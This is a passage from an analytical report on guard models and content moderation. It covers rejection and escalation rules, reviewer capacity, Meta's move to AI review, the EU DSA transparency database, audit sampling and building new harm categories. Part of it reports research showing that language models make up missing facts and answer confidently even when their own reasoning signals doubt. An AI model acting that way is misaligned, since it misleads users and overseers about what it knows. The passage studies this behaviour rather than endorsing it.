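The drop was smallest in mathematics and much larger in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem and then find that it isn't listed, while in ethics it has to compare the options. Deciding whether a request is harmful seems closer to ethics, so the mathematics results may overstate how well guard models would do.

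### Novelty and harm

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag harmless ones along with harmful ones. The out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", which are unknown only because nobody built those functions into the chatbot. An operator who added an unknown class to a guard model would still have to separate the harmless messages in it from those that are harmful in ways the taxonomy doesn't list.

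Suppose a guard handles a million messages a day, of which 20,000 are unfamiliar, and 20 of those are new harms. With Haiku's error rates on CLINC150, it would flag about 17,000 of the unfamiliar messages and about 34,000 (3.5%) of the familiar ones. About 17 of these 51,000 flagged messages would be new harms, or one in 3,000, assuming new harms are as easy to detect as the other unfamiliar messages.

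They may well be harder. Vaze and colleagues distinguish semantic novelty, where an input belongs to a new class, from changes in surface features, such as a picture's style. A detector that responds to surface features might flag a harmless message in an uncommon dialect and miss the letters, which read like ordinary family correspondence.

A grieving daughter might ask a chatbot for the same letters so she could read them herself. Her request would be just as unfamiliar as the man's, and an unknown class would treat the two alike. His is harmful because he plans to send the letters to someone else to change that person's mind.

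## Abstaining and escalating to a reviewer

A classifier that can't distinguish the man's request from the grieving daughter's could abstain, giving neither request a label. Abstaining differs from assigning an "unknown" class, because that label is still a claim about the input. After abstaining, the system usually escalates the case, passing it to a person or a stronger model for a decision.

### Chow's rule

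C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for abstaining in two papers, from 1957 and 1970, which *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites. The first was about character recognition. In the form given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. Choosing label $k$ is a mistake with probability $1 - \eta_k(x)$, so that is also its expected cost. The cheapest label is the most probable one. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the true class, so the system should reject when

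$$1 - \max_k \eta_k(x) \geq c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \max_k \eta_k(x) \leq 1 - c$$

If a review is a fifth as bad as a mistake, $c$ is 0.2 and the system should keep any label with a probability above 80%. With two classes, it should reject when the probability of harm is between 20% and 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only has to put each input on the correct side of these limits, so its probabilities don't need to be exact. For example, 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

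In moderation the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, therefore uses a cost $C_{fn}$ for leaving up a harmful post, $C_{fp}$ for removing a harmless one and $C_h$ for a human review. If $p$ is the probability of harm, leaving the post up costs $C_{fn}\,p$ on average and removing it costs $C_{fp}(1-p)$. Escalation is cheaper than both when

$$\frac{C_h}{C_{fn}} < p < 1 - \frac{C_h}{C_{fp}}$$

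If a missed harm counts as a loss of 1,000, a wrongly removed post as 2 and a review as 1, the system should escalate every post whose probability of harm is between 0.1% and 50%. Most posts near the lower limit are harmless, but missing a harm is so much worse than an unnecessary review that checking them is still worthwhile.

Rejecting more cases lowers coverage (the share of cases the system decides by itself) and usually lowers the error rate on the rest. Suppose a classifier gives its label a probability of 99% on 800 posts, 85% on 150 and 60% on 50, and these probabilities are accurate. The table uses Chow's single cost for mistakes, with $c = 0.2$.

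| Posts sent to review | Coverage | Error rate on the rest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.1% | 50.5 |
| The 50 least certain | 95% | 3.2% | 40.5 |
| The 200 least certain | 80% | 1.0% | 48.0 |

The last row has the lowest error rate but not the lowest cost, because reviewing the middle group costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in practice, and cites work showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. Like other confidence thresholds, the rule also handles ambiguous cases better than new kinds of cases. Softmax gave the letters in the earlier example a 97.6% probability of impersonation, so Chow's rule would keep that label unless the designer rated a review less than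 2.4% as bad as a mistake.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same price for every rejection, no matter who receives the case. But reviewers also make mistakes, and more on some kinds of content than on others. Learning to defer takes these mistakes into account. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, gives the loss as

$$L = \mathbb{1}[\rho(x) = 0]\, L_M(y, y_M) + \mathbb{1}[\rho(x) = 1]\, L_H(y, y_H)$$

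The function $\rho$ assigns input $x$ to the machine (0) or the human (1). The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $L_M$ is the loss from the machine's answer $y_M$ when the correct answer is $y$, and $L_H$ is the loss from the human's answer $y_H$.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 75% of satirical posts and 70% of posts in a regional dialect. Reviewers correctly classify 95% of the satirical posts but only 60% of the dialect posts, because few of them know the dialect. Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$ would escalate both kinds, while a system that had learned to defer would escalate the satire and let the model decide the dialect posts.

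To train such a system, developers need the reviewers' answers and the correct labels for the same cases. If those labels come from the taxonomy, the reviewer and the model both count as right when they pass the letters, so the system would learn that deferring such cases gains nothing.

Reviewers' time is also limited. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly set two thresholds on a post's expected harm. They remove posts above the upper one, keep posts below the lower one and review the rest. Fixed thresholds can overload reviewers on a busy day and waste their time on a quiet one.

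An average can also hide rare but severe harm. Lykouris and Weng let $c$ stand for the harm a post does if it stays up, with a negative value for a post that does good. Without a review, the platform must treat all posts of one type the same way, and its expected loss is

$$r = \min\big(E[\max(c, 0)],\ E[\max(-c, 0)]\big)$$

The first term is the harm done if the platform keeps every post of that type, and the second is the good lost if it removes them all. If half the posts of a type do one unit of harm and half do one unit of good, the average harm is 0, so the posts look borderline, and $r$ is 0.5. In another type, 99% of posts do one unit of good and 1% do 60 units of harm. The average harm is −0.39, so these posts look safer, but $r$ is 0.6, so reviewing them prevents more loss. Affectionate family letters could easily belong to the second type.

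Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that sends a post to review when the loss that review would prevent, over the time people are likely to see the post, outweighs the delay to other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They proved that the algorithm's average loss, compared with an ideal policy under the same staffing, grows no faster than the square root of the longest time posts stay in view. Relying only on AI or only on people can produce a loss that grows in direct proportion to that time.

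The system also can't learn from posts that nobody reviews, as with the reports that Meta closed unread. The learning version of Lykouris and Weng's algorithm therefore sends some posts to review mainly because their labels would improve later decisions, with at most one such post waiting at a time. This could bring a new harm to a reviewer's attention, but their model assumes that a reviewer always judges a post's harm correctly, which is doubtful when the harm is new.

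### Whether language models abstain when they should

A language model can also abstain in words, by saying that it doesn't know or that information is missing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kg, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Other questions contain false premises, concern events after the model's training or have no known answer. The researchers also removed necessary facts from ordinary mathematics and science problems.

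The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. They often made up the missing fact and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning included doubts. A carefully worded system prompt helped but didn't fix the problem.

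A small language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention and was right on 88% of a sample that people checked. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces the judge's prompt, which includes the answer key's entry on whether the model should have abstained. This could bias the judge towards the expected answer.

The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six vision-language models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for a robot. They abstained in 41.3% of cases where the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but in only 2.6% of cases where it was unclear which object the instruction meant. Size made little difference within the GPT 5.4 family, and more reasoning may encourage a model to devise a workaround instead of recognising that it shouldn't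 act. GPT-5 did much better on Kim and Jung's mathematics questions, but their prompt told it to abstain if no option was valid.

Guard models may detect the problem without reporting it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a question is solvable, yet fail to abstain when it isn't. An operator might therefore learn more from a guard model's probabilities than from its written verdict.

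*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) discusses putting Chow's rule into a prompt. The prompt tells the model that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so it should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$, which is Chow's rule with $t = 1 - c$. In an earlier case study it describes, four frontier models abstained more often as $t$ rose, but at $t = 0.75$ and $t = 0.9$ all of them scored lower than if they had always abstained. Other studies it cites got better results by applying the threshold to the model's confidence afterwards. Instructions and answer options also had a strong effect. An operator should probably give the guard an explicit option to abstain and enforce the threshold in software.

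These tests use questions that have no good answer, but a guard model asked about the letters can correctly answer "safe" under its policy. *PhantomBench* (2026) may offer a closer test. It reports that models' behaviour on invented concepts is a reliable proxy for their behaviour on rare real ones, so developers could perhaps test guards on invented harms before real examples exist.

### Review capacity in an invented example

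When a system abstains, the platform still has to decide what to do with the content while it waits for a reviewer. A post left up can do the same harm as one the platform has allowed, and hiding it has the same effect as blocking it until someone decides. An escalation can also come too late, as when Uber's test car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg.

Suppose a platform handles 10 million items a day, of which 1,000 are novel harms. Its unusually good detector for unfamiliar content catches 80% of the novel harms and wrongly flags 5% of harmless items. The detector flags 500,750 items a day, of which 800, or about one in 626, are harmful.

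The platform's staff can review 20,000 items a day, about 4% of those flagged. If they choose at random, about 32 of the 800 harms reach a reviewer. If reviewers recognise 70% of the harms they see, they stop about 22 of the original 1,000. Reviewing every flagged item would take 25 times as many staff.

The platform could also allow or block all the flagged items. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged item is harmful, $H$ the cost of a harm that gets through, $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless item, $c$ the cost of a review and $d$ the share of harms that a reviewer recognises. The expected costs per flagged item are

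$$\text{allow: } pH \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)B \qquad \text{escalate: } c + p(1-d)H$$

The formula for escalation leaves out harmless items that reviewers wrongly block and any harm done while an item waits for review. With $p = 0.0016$, $H = 1000$, $B = 2$, $c = 1$ and $d = 0.7$, the expected loss per item is 1.6 for allowing, about 2.0 for blocking and 1.48 for escalating. Escalating has the lowest expected loss, but it is only 0.12 per item lower than allowing everything.

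That saving depends on someone reading every flagged item. If the unread 96% time out into "allow", as most unread reports did at Meta in 2024, the average cost is

$$0.04 \times 1.48 + 0.96 \times 1.6 \approx 1.595$$

The timeout cuts the saving from 0.12 to about 0.005 per item, a 96% reduction. The next table shows how the ranking changes with $H$.

| Cost of a missed harm, $H$ | Allow all | Block all | Escalate, all read | Escalate, 4% read and the rest allowed |
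|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 1.60 |
| 3,000 | 4.80 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 4.71 |

Even with enough staff, escalation gives the lowest average loss only when $H$ is between about 890 and 2,080. Allowing is better below that range because reviewing adds more loss than it prevents, and blocking is better above it because reviewers miss 30% of the harms. At $H = 3000$, a queue that allows unread items when they time out has more than twice the average loss of blocking everything. If it blocked them instead, the average loss would be about 2.02.

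Blocking would stop nearly half a million harmless items every day, so the result also depends heavily on $B$. $H$ is the hardest to estimate, because the platform would have to put a number on a harm that nobody there has yet described.

### Choosing which cases to escalate

Choosing cases better could help more than adding staff. Doubling the staff in the example would bring 64 harms to a reviewer. A ranking that made each reviewed item ten times as likely to be harmful would bring 320 with the same staff. But a ranking like Meta's, which favours known violations, could do worse than random selection.

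Yadav compared two signals for choosing cases, using a commercial model that costs about \$250 per 10 million comments. The model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 142,658 online comments, for example whether it was toxic, a threat or an insult. One signal was the model's uncertainty about toxicity in general. The other was its average uncertainty about six specific kinds of toxicity.

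Uncertainty about specific kinds of toxicity was better at finding comments on which human raters disagreed, with an AUROC of 75%, compared with 46% for uncertainty about whether a comment was toxic at all. The model was sometimes very confident about sarcastic or coded remarks that divided raters. It gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, although only 30% of raters considered it toxic. Uncertainty about the general question worked better for limiting the consequences of wrong decisions, so an operator needs a separate signal for each purpose.

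The specific questions did not work better for every model. On a smaller set of comments, the general toxicity score from Google's specialised Perspective classifier was better at identifying disagreement. Neither signal would necessarily identify the letters, since a model could classify them with high confidence as containing no threats or insults.

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a different trigger for review. The system processes a plain English version and a mixed-language version of each text, and escalates the text if the two lead to different actions. This should help with familiar harms in unfamiliar wording. It wouldn't help with the letters if the system allowed both versions.

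*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more relevant design, a moderation model that can answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". "Inconclusive evidence" covers cases such as a blurred image or a missing transcript, which go to senior reviewers. "Inconclusive definition" covers gaps in the policy, including situations that the guidelines don't address, and prompts a policy update or retraining. If the model gave this last answer for the letters, the case could reach someone able to change the rules. But that would require that the model classified the missing rule as a gap and didn't just answer "no".

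A second model then uses the first model's token probabilities, stated confidence and two "inconclusive" answers to estimate the probability that the first model is correct. The system escalates when this estimate falls below a threshold. Bachar and colleagues report that this method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing uncertainty measures across several language models and two moderation datasets. Asking the moderation model to reason step by step inflated its confidence, so they left the reasoning signals out of their main results.

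They set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an undetected mistake. With accurate probabilities and perfect reviewers, escalation would lower the expected cost only if the model had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. They estimated the cost of a mistake from the business a company loses when customers leave, so the distress of the woman who receives the letters would count only if it led to a lost customer.

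### Reviewers who use the same list

In the invented example, reviewers recognise 70% of new harms. That rate may be too optimistic if they work from the same taxonomy as the classifier. A reviewer whose checklist covers only threats, fraud and impersonation might find the letters disturbing and still have to choose "no violation".

Escalating costs less than allowing only if $pdH > c$. With the numbers above, $d$ must exceed 0.625. If the checklist reduced $d$ to 0.1, reviewers would usually confirm the classifier's mistake, and escalation would cost 2.44 per item, more than either allowing or blocking everything.

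This may have happened in Meta's 2026 deepfake case, where the company's experts left the video up. Yadav describes escalation as a shift of authority that doesn't necessarily reveal an objective truth. For a new harm, the extra authority helps only if the reviewer can act without a matching rule or send the case to someone who writes the rules.

Senior staff with that freedom would be expensive, and they might disagree with one another. A cheaper option would be to let ordinary reviewers choose "harmful, but no rule applies" and give a reason. They would still need time to think about the case, and a strict hourly target for decisions could leave them too little.

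### Language models in place of reviewers

At Meta, the reviewer is increasingly another language model. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for content enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. By July these models had replaced half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times story summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned for AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

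Cheaper review could solve the capacity problem. Suppose a model in the invented example reviews each item at a cost of 0.01 and recognises 30% of new harms. Its expected cost is $0.01 + 0.0016 \times 0.7 \times 1000 = 1.13$ per item, compared with 1.48 for the human reviewers. It could also read all 500,750 flagged items and stop 240 harms, while the human team stops about 22. Even a model that recognised 1% of new harms would save slightly more than it cost, if it made no wrongful removals.

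Meta has some evidence that its systems detect abuse that people miss. One prevented an account takeover by linking a login from a new place, a password change and profile edits, each of which could look harmless to a reviewer. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta also reports that its newer systems make, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

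These figures concern violations of existing rules. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and the Community Standards remain the same. If those reviewers would pass the letters, a model that also passes them counts as correct. heise online reports that the training data included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so the models may also have learned those reviewers' blind spots.

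Meta earlier used language models to remove items from review queues when it was confident that they broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, which covers the first quarter of 2025. This saves reviewers time on harmless posts, but if the model is confidently wrong about a new harm, removing the item also removes the chance that a reviewer will notice.

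In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was causing errors. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarise the story. Employees described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half their staff. Escalating an unusual case requires a team to receive it, but one employee had repeatedly tried to contact colleagues about a problem and found that their teams no longer existed.

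Most of the employees' complaints were about harmless content that the AI removed, especially in languages other than English. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The group may also have received more reports, so the increase doesn't prove that the new models were responsible. Meta denies political bias and says that users can appeal.

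The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the potential benefits of AI in content moderation in March but warned that it still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, called for regular audits and independent oversight. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study in October that draws on confidential access to Meta's system. Among other things, it asks for public comments on how platforms should route cases and escalate them to people.

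People at Meta still make some decisions, such as reports to the police and final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts, but the daughter's complaint about the letters is neither of these. Meta has also begun to use AI to measure how common violations are, so one model could miss the letters when reviewing her complaint, and another could miss them when estimating how much harm remains on the platform.

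## Auditing the default category and writing new ones

Escalation surfaces only cases that a classifier or a user has already flagged. To find gaps in its taxonomy, an operator must also examine cases that received a default label and were never escalated. The European Union runs a very large public collection of such labels, though it covers only one kind of decision.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

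Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement covers the type of restriction, the grounds for it and the facts behind it. Online platforms also file each statement, without personal data, in the DSA Transparency Database.

In August 2026 the European Commission counted 3,714,634,412 statements from 365 platforms over the previous 180 days. The most reported violation was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", ahead of unsafe or prohibited products and breaches of consumer information rules. The 180-day total changes quickly, and rose from 2.4 billion in June to 3.8 billion by early September.

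The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the reporting template. A platform must choose one main category from 16. Fourteen name a subject, such as animal welfare, self-harm or scams. The other two are default categories, one for other breaches of the platform's terms and one for notices that don't specify what is illegal. The platform must also state whether it acted on the law or on its own terms, and describe the facts in up to 5,000 characters. Extra categories and keywords are optional. If a platform picks the keyword "not captured by any other keyword", it can explain the choice in up to 500 characters, but doesn't have to.

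Named categories can also contain default categories. *Data services act SE* (2026), a filing by the telecoms company GlobalConnect, has a row for violence "not captured by any other sub-category" and a similar row for products.

Much of the database concerns shopping. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Maynard's blog post based on the Commission's monthly totals, reports that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements. These number hundreds of millions a month, and nearly all concern product listings that Google removed as out of scope for the marketplace. The post gives no percentage, but *A Legal and Empirical Analysis of the DSA Transparency Database* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found that Google Shopping filed 52.2% of the November 2023 statements based on a platform's terms. Google Shopping gave a promotional overlay on an image as the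 reason in 37% of its statements, so nearly a fifth of all terms-based statements that month were about advertising text on product pictures.

A large "other" category doesn't necessarily contain many unrecognised harms. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (*Towards More Granular Reasoning*, 2026) point out that the list of categories consists mainly of harms, while platforms also enforce commercial and procedural rules. A platform that blocks a seller for failing an identity check has no category for that decision.

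### What the labels leave out

The same label also covers content that has a more specific category. Until July 2025 it was called "scope of platform service". ITIF, an American think tank, complained in *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* that this label could mean nudity, prohibited goods or an unsupported language, and so gave little idea of which rule a user had broken. The Commission has since changed the name, but the overlap remains. Ranucci and colleagues note that the keywords for "other violation" include age-specific restrictions and goods not permitted on the platform, although the list has separate categories for protecting minors and for prohibited products. Anything that breaks a specific rule in a platform's terms also breaks the terms, so both labels apply, and the template gives no rule for choosing between them.

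Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort passages from 447 policy documents, published by 31 services, into the EU's categories. The model used "other violation" for 21.4% of its labels, more than any other category. They argue that the design of the list may contribute to vague reporting, since a language model has no legal risk to avoid. This part of their evidence is weak, because when one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only 12% of the model's uses of "other violation" matched the researcher's labels.

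They also misread their source when they write that over 99.8% of statements cite the catch-all category. In that source, a study by Kaushal and colleagues, 99.8% is the share of statements based on a platform's terms rather than the law. These statements can still have a specific category, such as self-harm.

The free-text fields could make up for a vague category, but platforms mostly fill them with standard text. Kaushal and colleagues found the same paragraph in 99.5% of Google Shopping's statements. Facebook gave the same reason for every terms-based decision, a violation of "sections 3.2" of its terms of service.

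The July 2025 revision was meant to make the data easier to check. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, the database now uses the same categories as the platforms' own transparency reports, so anyone can compare the two. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025. YouTube's report listed 29.95 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content under its terms, but the database held only 0.17 million. The content types were also unreliable. X filed about 218,000 statements and marked almost all of them as synthetic media, while TikTok filed 169 million and never used that type. A researcher who used that type to search for deepfakes would therefore get almost all of X's statements and none of TikTok's.

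An outsider can't look at the content to settle such questions. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) criticises the lack of context in the statements and cites a proposal to include links or other identifiers where possible. In July 2026 the European Commission's search page showed a Google Shopping decision and a TikTok decision with the same restriction type and "other violation" label, though the two could have had almost nothing else in common.

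Above all, the database records only the actions platforms took. It can show how much information a vague label loses, but not how many harms platforms missed, because they file nothing when they leave content up. A platform that suspended the account in the dead mother's name would file a statement, perhaps under "other violation", but if it found no violation, the database would have no record of the letters.

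### What a clean sample can rule out

To estimate how much harm it misses, a platform has to read a random sample of the items it left alone. Suppose that auditors read $n$ items and find nothing harmful. If a share $p$ of all such items is harmful, the probability of a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

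When a sample of 1,000 items contains no harmful ones, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the harmful share at about 0.3%. On a platform that handles 10 million items a day, that would allow up to 30,000 harmful items daily. The true number could be zero, since the rule gives only an upper limit.

The invented platform in the section on escalation had 1,000 novel harms a day among 10 million items, a rate of 0.01%. A random sample of 1,000 items would have a 10% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, the auditors would have to read about 30,000 items, which is a day and a half of work for the platform's entire review staff. Among the items flagged by the platform's detector for unfamiliar content, about one in 626 was harmful, so reading 1,900 of those would give them the same chance. But that sample would exclude the 200 harms a day that the detector misses, so the platform needs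 a random sample as well.

The rule assumes that the auditors choose items at random, that the items are independent and that the rate is steady. A harm that arrives in bursts, such as a campaign that lasts one weekend, could easily fall between two samples.

The most doubtful assumption is that the auditors recognise every harm they read. If they recognise only a share $d$ of them, the limit rises to $3/(nd)$. The table gives this limit for a sample of 1,000 items in which the auditors found no harms.

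| Share of harms that auditors recognise | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful items a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 70% | 0.43% | 43,000 |
| 10% | 3% | 300,000 |

If the auditors take letters like the man's for ordinary family correspondence, $d$ is zero and a clean sample sets no limit on how common that harm is. A platform could estimate $d$ by having someone write examples of unlisted harms and hiding them in the sample. The estimate would probably be too high, because anyone who writes such examples has already thought of the harm.

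### Types that turn up once

Auditors who do find unlisted harms can estimate how many items belong to types they haven't met yet. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of types that appear exactly once:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of those types and $n$ is the number of items in the sample. Suppose auditors read 2,000 random items and sort them into types, counting all harmless items as one type. If 12 types of harm appear exactly once, the estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. At 10 million items a day, about 60,000 would belong to types of harm the auditors have not seen.

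If we pick one item at random from the sample of 2,000, the chance that none of the other 1,999 shares its type is 12 in 2,000, because 12 items are the only ones of their type. The next new item should have nearly the same chance of being a type that the sample doesn't contain.

The estimate covers the share of items but not the number of missing types. The 60,000 items could belong to three types or to thousands, and they could be trivial or severe. Twelve is also a small number. A second sample might well contain 8 or 16 such types, which would give 0.4% or 0.8%.

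The Good-Turing estimate, like the rule of three, requires items to be sampled randomly and independently. It also depends on how finely the auditors divide harms. If a sample contains one letter from a dead mother and one from a dead father, treating them as separate types raises the estimate because each type appears only once. Treating them as one type adds nothing to the estimate because that type appears twice.

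An auditor who fails to recognise a harm counts it as harmless, so a type that should have appeared once disappears from $N_1$. If the auditors overlooked half of the 12, the estimate would fall to 0.3%, and the taxonomy would look more complete because they had missed harms. The estimate is useful mainly for deciding when to stop. If it keeps falling as a competent team reads more items, the team has probably seen most of what it can recognise.

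### Nine categories from annotators' notes

Once auditors find harms outside the list, someone has to turn them into categories. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA did this while building a training set for guard models.

The taxonomy began with 12 core categories, including violence, harassment and privacy. Twelve annotators in the United States read prompts and chatbot conversations, and at least three labelled each item. If an item was harmful but fitted no category, annotators chose "other" and then had to pick from a set of possible extra categories or describe the hazard in their own words, with an explanation. The EU template makes the equivalent note optional.

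The researchers later sorted these notes into nine new categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorised advice
- politics, misinformation and conspiracy
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware
- manipulation

The last of these would probably cover the man's letters. Some of the nine weren't complete surprises, since the annotators could choose from suggestions, and the researchers describe the new categories as sparse. Still, the free text recorded why an item didn't fit, which Star calls the first thing a residual category loses.

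To see whether the new categories helped, Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter guard model based on Llama 3.1. Both learned from the same examples with the same safe or unsafe verdicts. The first version's prompt listed only the core categories, with everything else under "other", while the second's had the full list. The table shows each version's F1 score for detecting harmful content in outside tests, as a percentage averaged over three training runs.

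| Test | Core list | Expanded list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set, prompts | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard test, prompts | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard test, responses | 75.3 | 77.1 |
| XSTest, responses | 78.9 | 84.7 |
| Average | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Average after adding refusals to the training data | 81.3 | 80.8 |

The expanded list improved the average by 1.6 points. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the many harms in the WildGuard data that are missing from the core list, such as phishing and malware. If they are right, naming a harm helped the model with the simpler question of whether a message is safe, even though the verdicts in its training data hadn't changed.

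The evidence for this is thin, however. Nearly all of the net gain comes from XSTest, where scores varied by about two points between training runs, and the expanded list did worse on OpenAI's set. When the researchers added 5,200 examples of a chatbot refusing harmful requests, the core list scored slightly higher than the expanded one. Naming a harm still makes it easier to count and route, even if detection scores don't improve.

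Annotators could also express doubt by marking an item "needs caution" if it was ambiguous or lacked context. This was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 items that people labelled. An operator could then treat these items as either safe or unsafe, as with Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. Ghosh and colleagues trained only the permissive model, which treats them as safe, and left the cautious one for future work. More than a quarter of the human-labelled items that count as safe under the permissive approach had been marked "needs caution", and the output of a guard model trained this way can't reflect that doubt.

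The team also tried to prepare the model for categories that did not exist yet. They added training dialogues in which a chatbot has to follow detailed instructions about permitted subjects, then tested the model on new rules written into its prompt. F1 rose from 89.5% to 94.1% for medical advice and from 69.9% to 77.2% for requests for explicit images. It rose by less than three points for financial and legal advice. The tests for the three kinds of advice used machine-written prompts, so real requests might be harder.

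### Clustering conversations

Reading random items is slow, and an annotator who sees one conversation at a time may miss a pattern that spans hundreds. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, groups conversations by similarity without a list of harms. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts the summaries into points in a space and groups nearby points into clusters. The language model names and describes each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

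Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engine rankings. No single conversation looked clearly abusive, but many accounts used prompts with the same structure. The company also compared Clio's clusters of conversations with the output of its own safety classifiers. The classifiers had missed some harmful requests because they asked for a translation, and had wrongly flagged harmless conversations about job applications and role-playing games. This comparison is a direct way to inspect a default category, because analysts can see groups of conversations that look worrying but are labeled "safe".

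Clustering still depends on the first summary. If the model summarises the man's request as "write an affectionate letter from a mother to her daughter", the software will put it with birthday greetings. If the summary mentions that the mother is dead, the software may put it with letters that grieving people asked for, and an analyst would still have to ask who would receive the letters.

Privacy rules also hide rare harms. Clio discards clusters that come from too few users, so that no description can identify a person. If the minimum were 50 users, a new fraud that 30 people attempt would either be discarded or end up in a larger cluster. Google researchers later proposed a similar system, Urania (2025), with a formal guarantee of differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. This protects users better but makes rare harms harder to detect.

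Anthropic took a different approach to monitoring AI agents that operate a computer. In hierarchical summarisation, which it described in 2025, a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, looking for harm that is visible only across many interactions. For example, thousands of individually harmless clicks on advertisements may come from a click farm. The same method might have connected the man's weekly letters, if he wrote them all from one account and the system kept his earlier requests.

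### What a revision costs

Adding a new category doesn't change the labels on old cases. In *AEGIS2.0*, items under "other" were fairly easy to relabel because they had notes, but items that annotators had called safe had none. Checking all 14,036 human-labelled items marked "safe" or "needs caution" against the nine new categories, with three readers each, would have taken about 42,000 more readings, almost half as many as in the original project. If nobody rereads these items, a guard model may be trained on some old examples that label manipulation as safe and new ones that label it as unsafe.

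Revising categories also breaks trend lines. When the Commission changed the EU database on 1 July 2025, statements filed before that date stayed under the old list. An analyst can still join the figures for "scope of platform service" to those for its renamed successor, but "pornography or sexualized content" has no direct successor in the Commission's table of changes. Nudity and adult sexual material are now keywords under "other violation". A chart of the old category would therefore fall to zero in July 2025 and the default category would grow, even if platforms kept removing the same content.

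Merged categories are easier to handle than divided ones. The database now has one keyword for misinformation, disinformation and foreign information manipulation, which used to have separate keywords. An analyst can continue the series by adding the old counts together, taking care not to double-count statements that carried more than one keyword. But when an operator splits a category, an analyst has to go back to the cases to divide the old totals.

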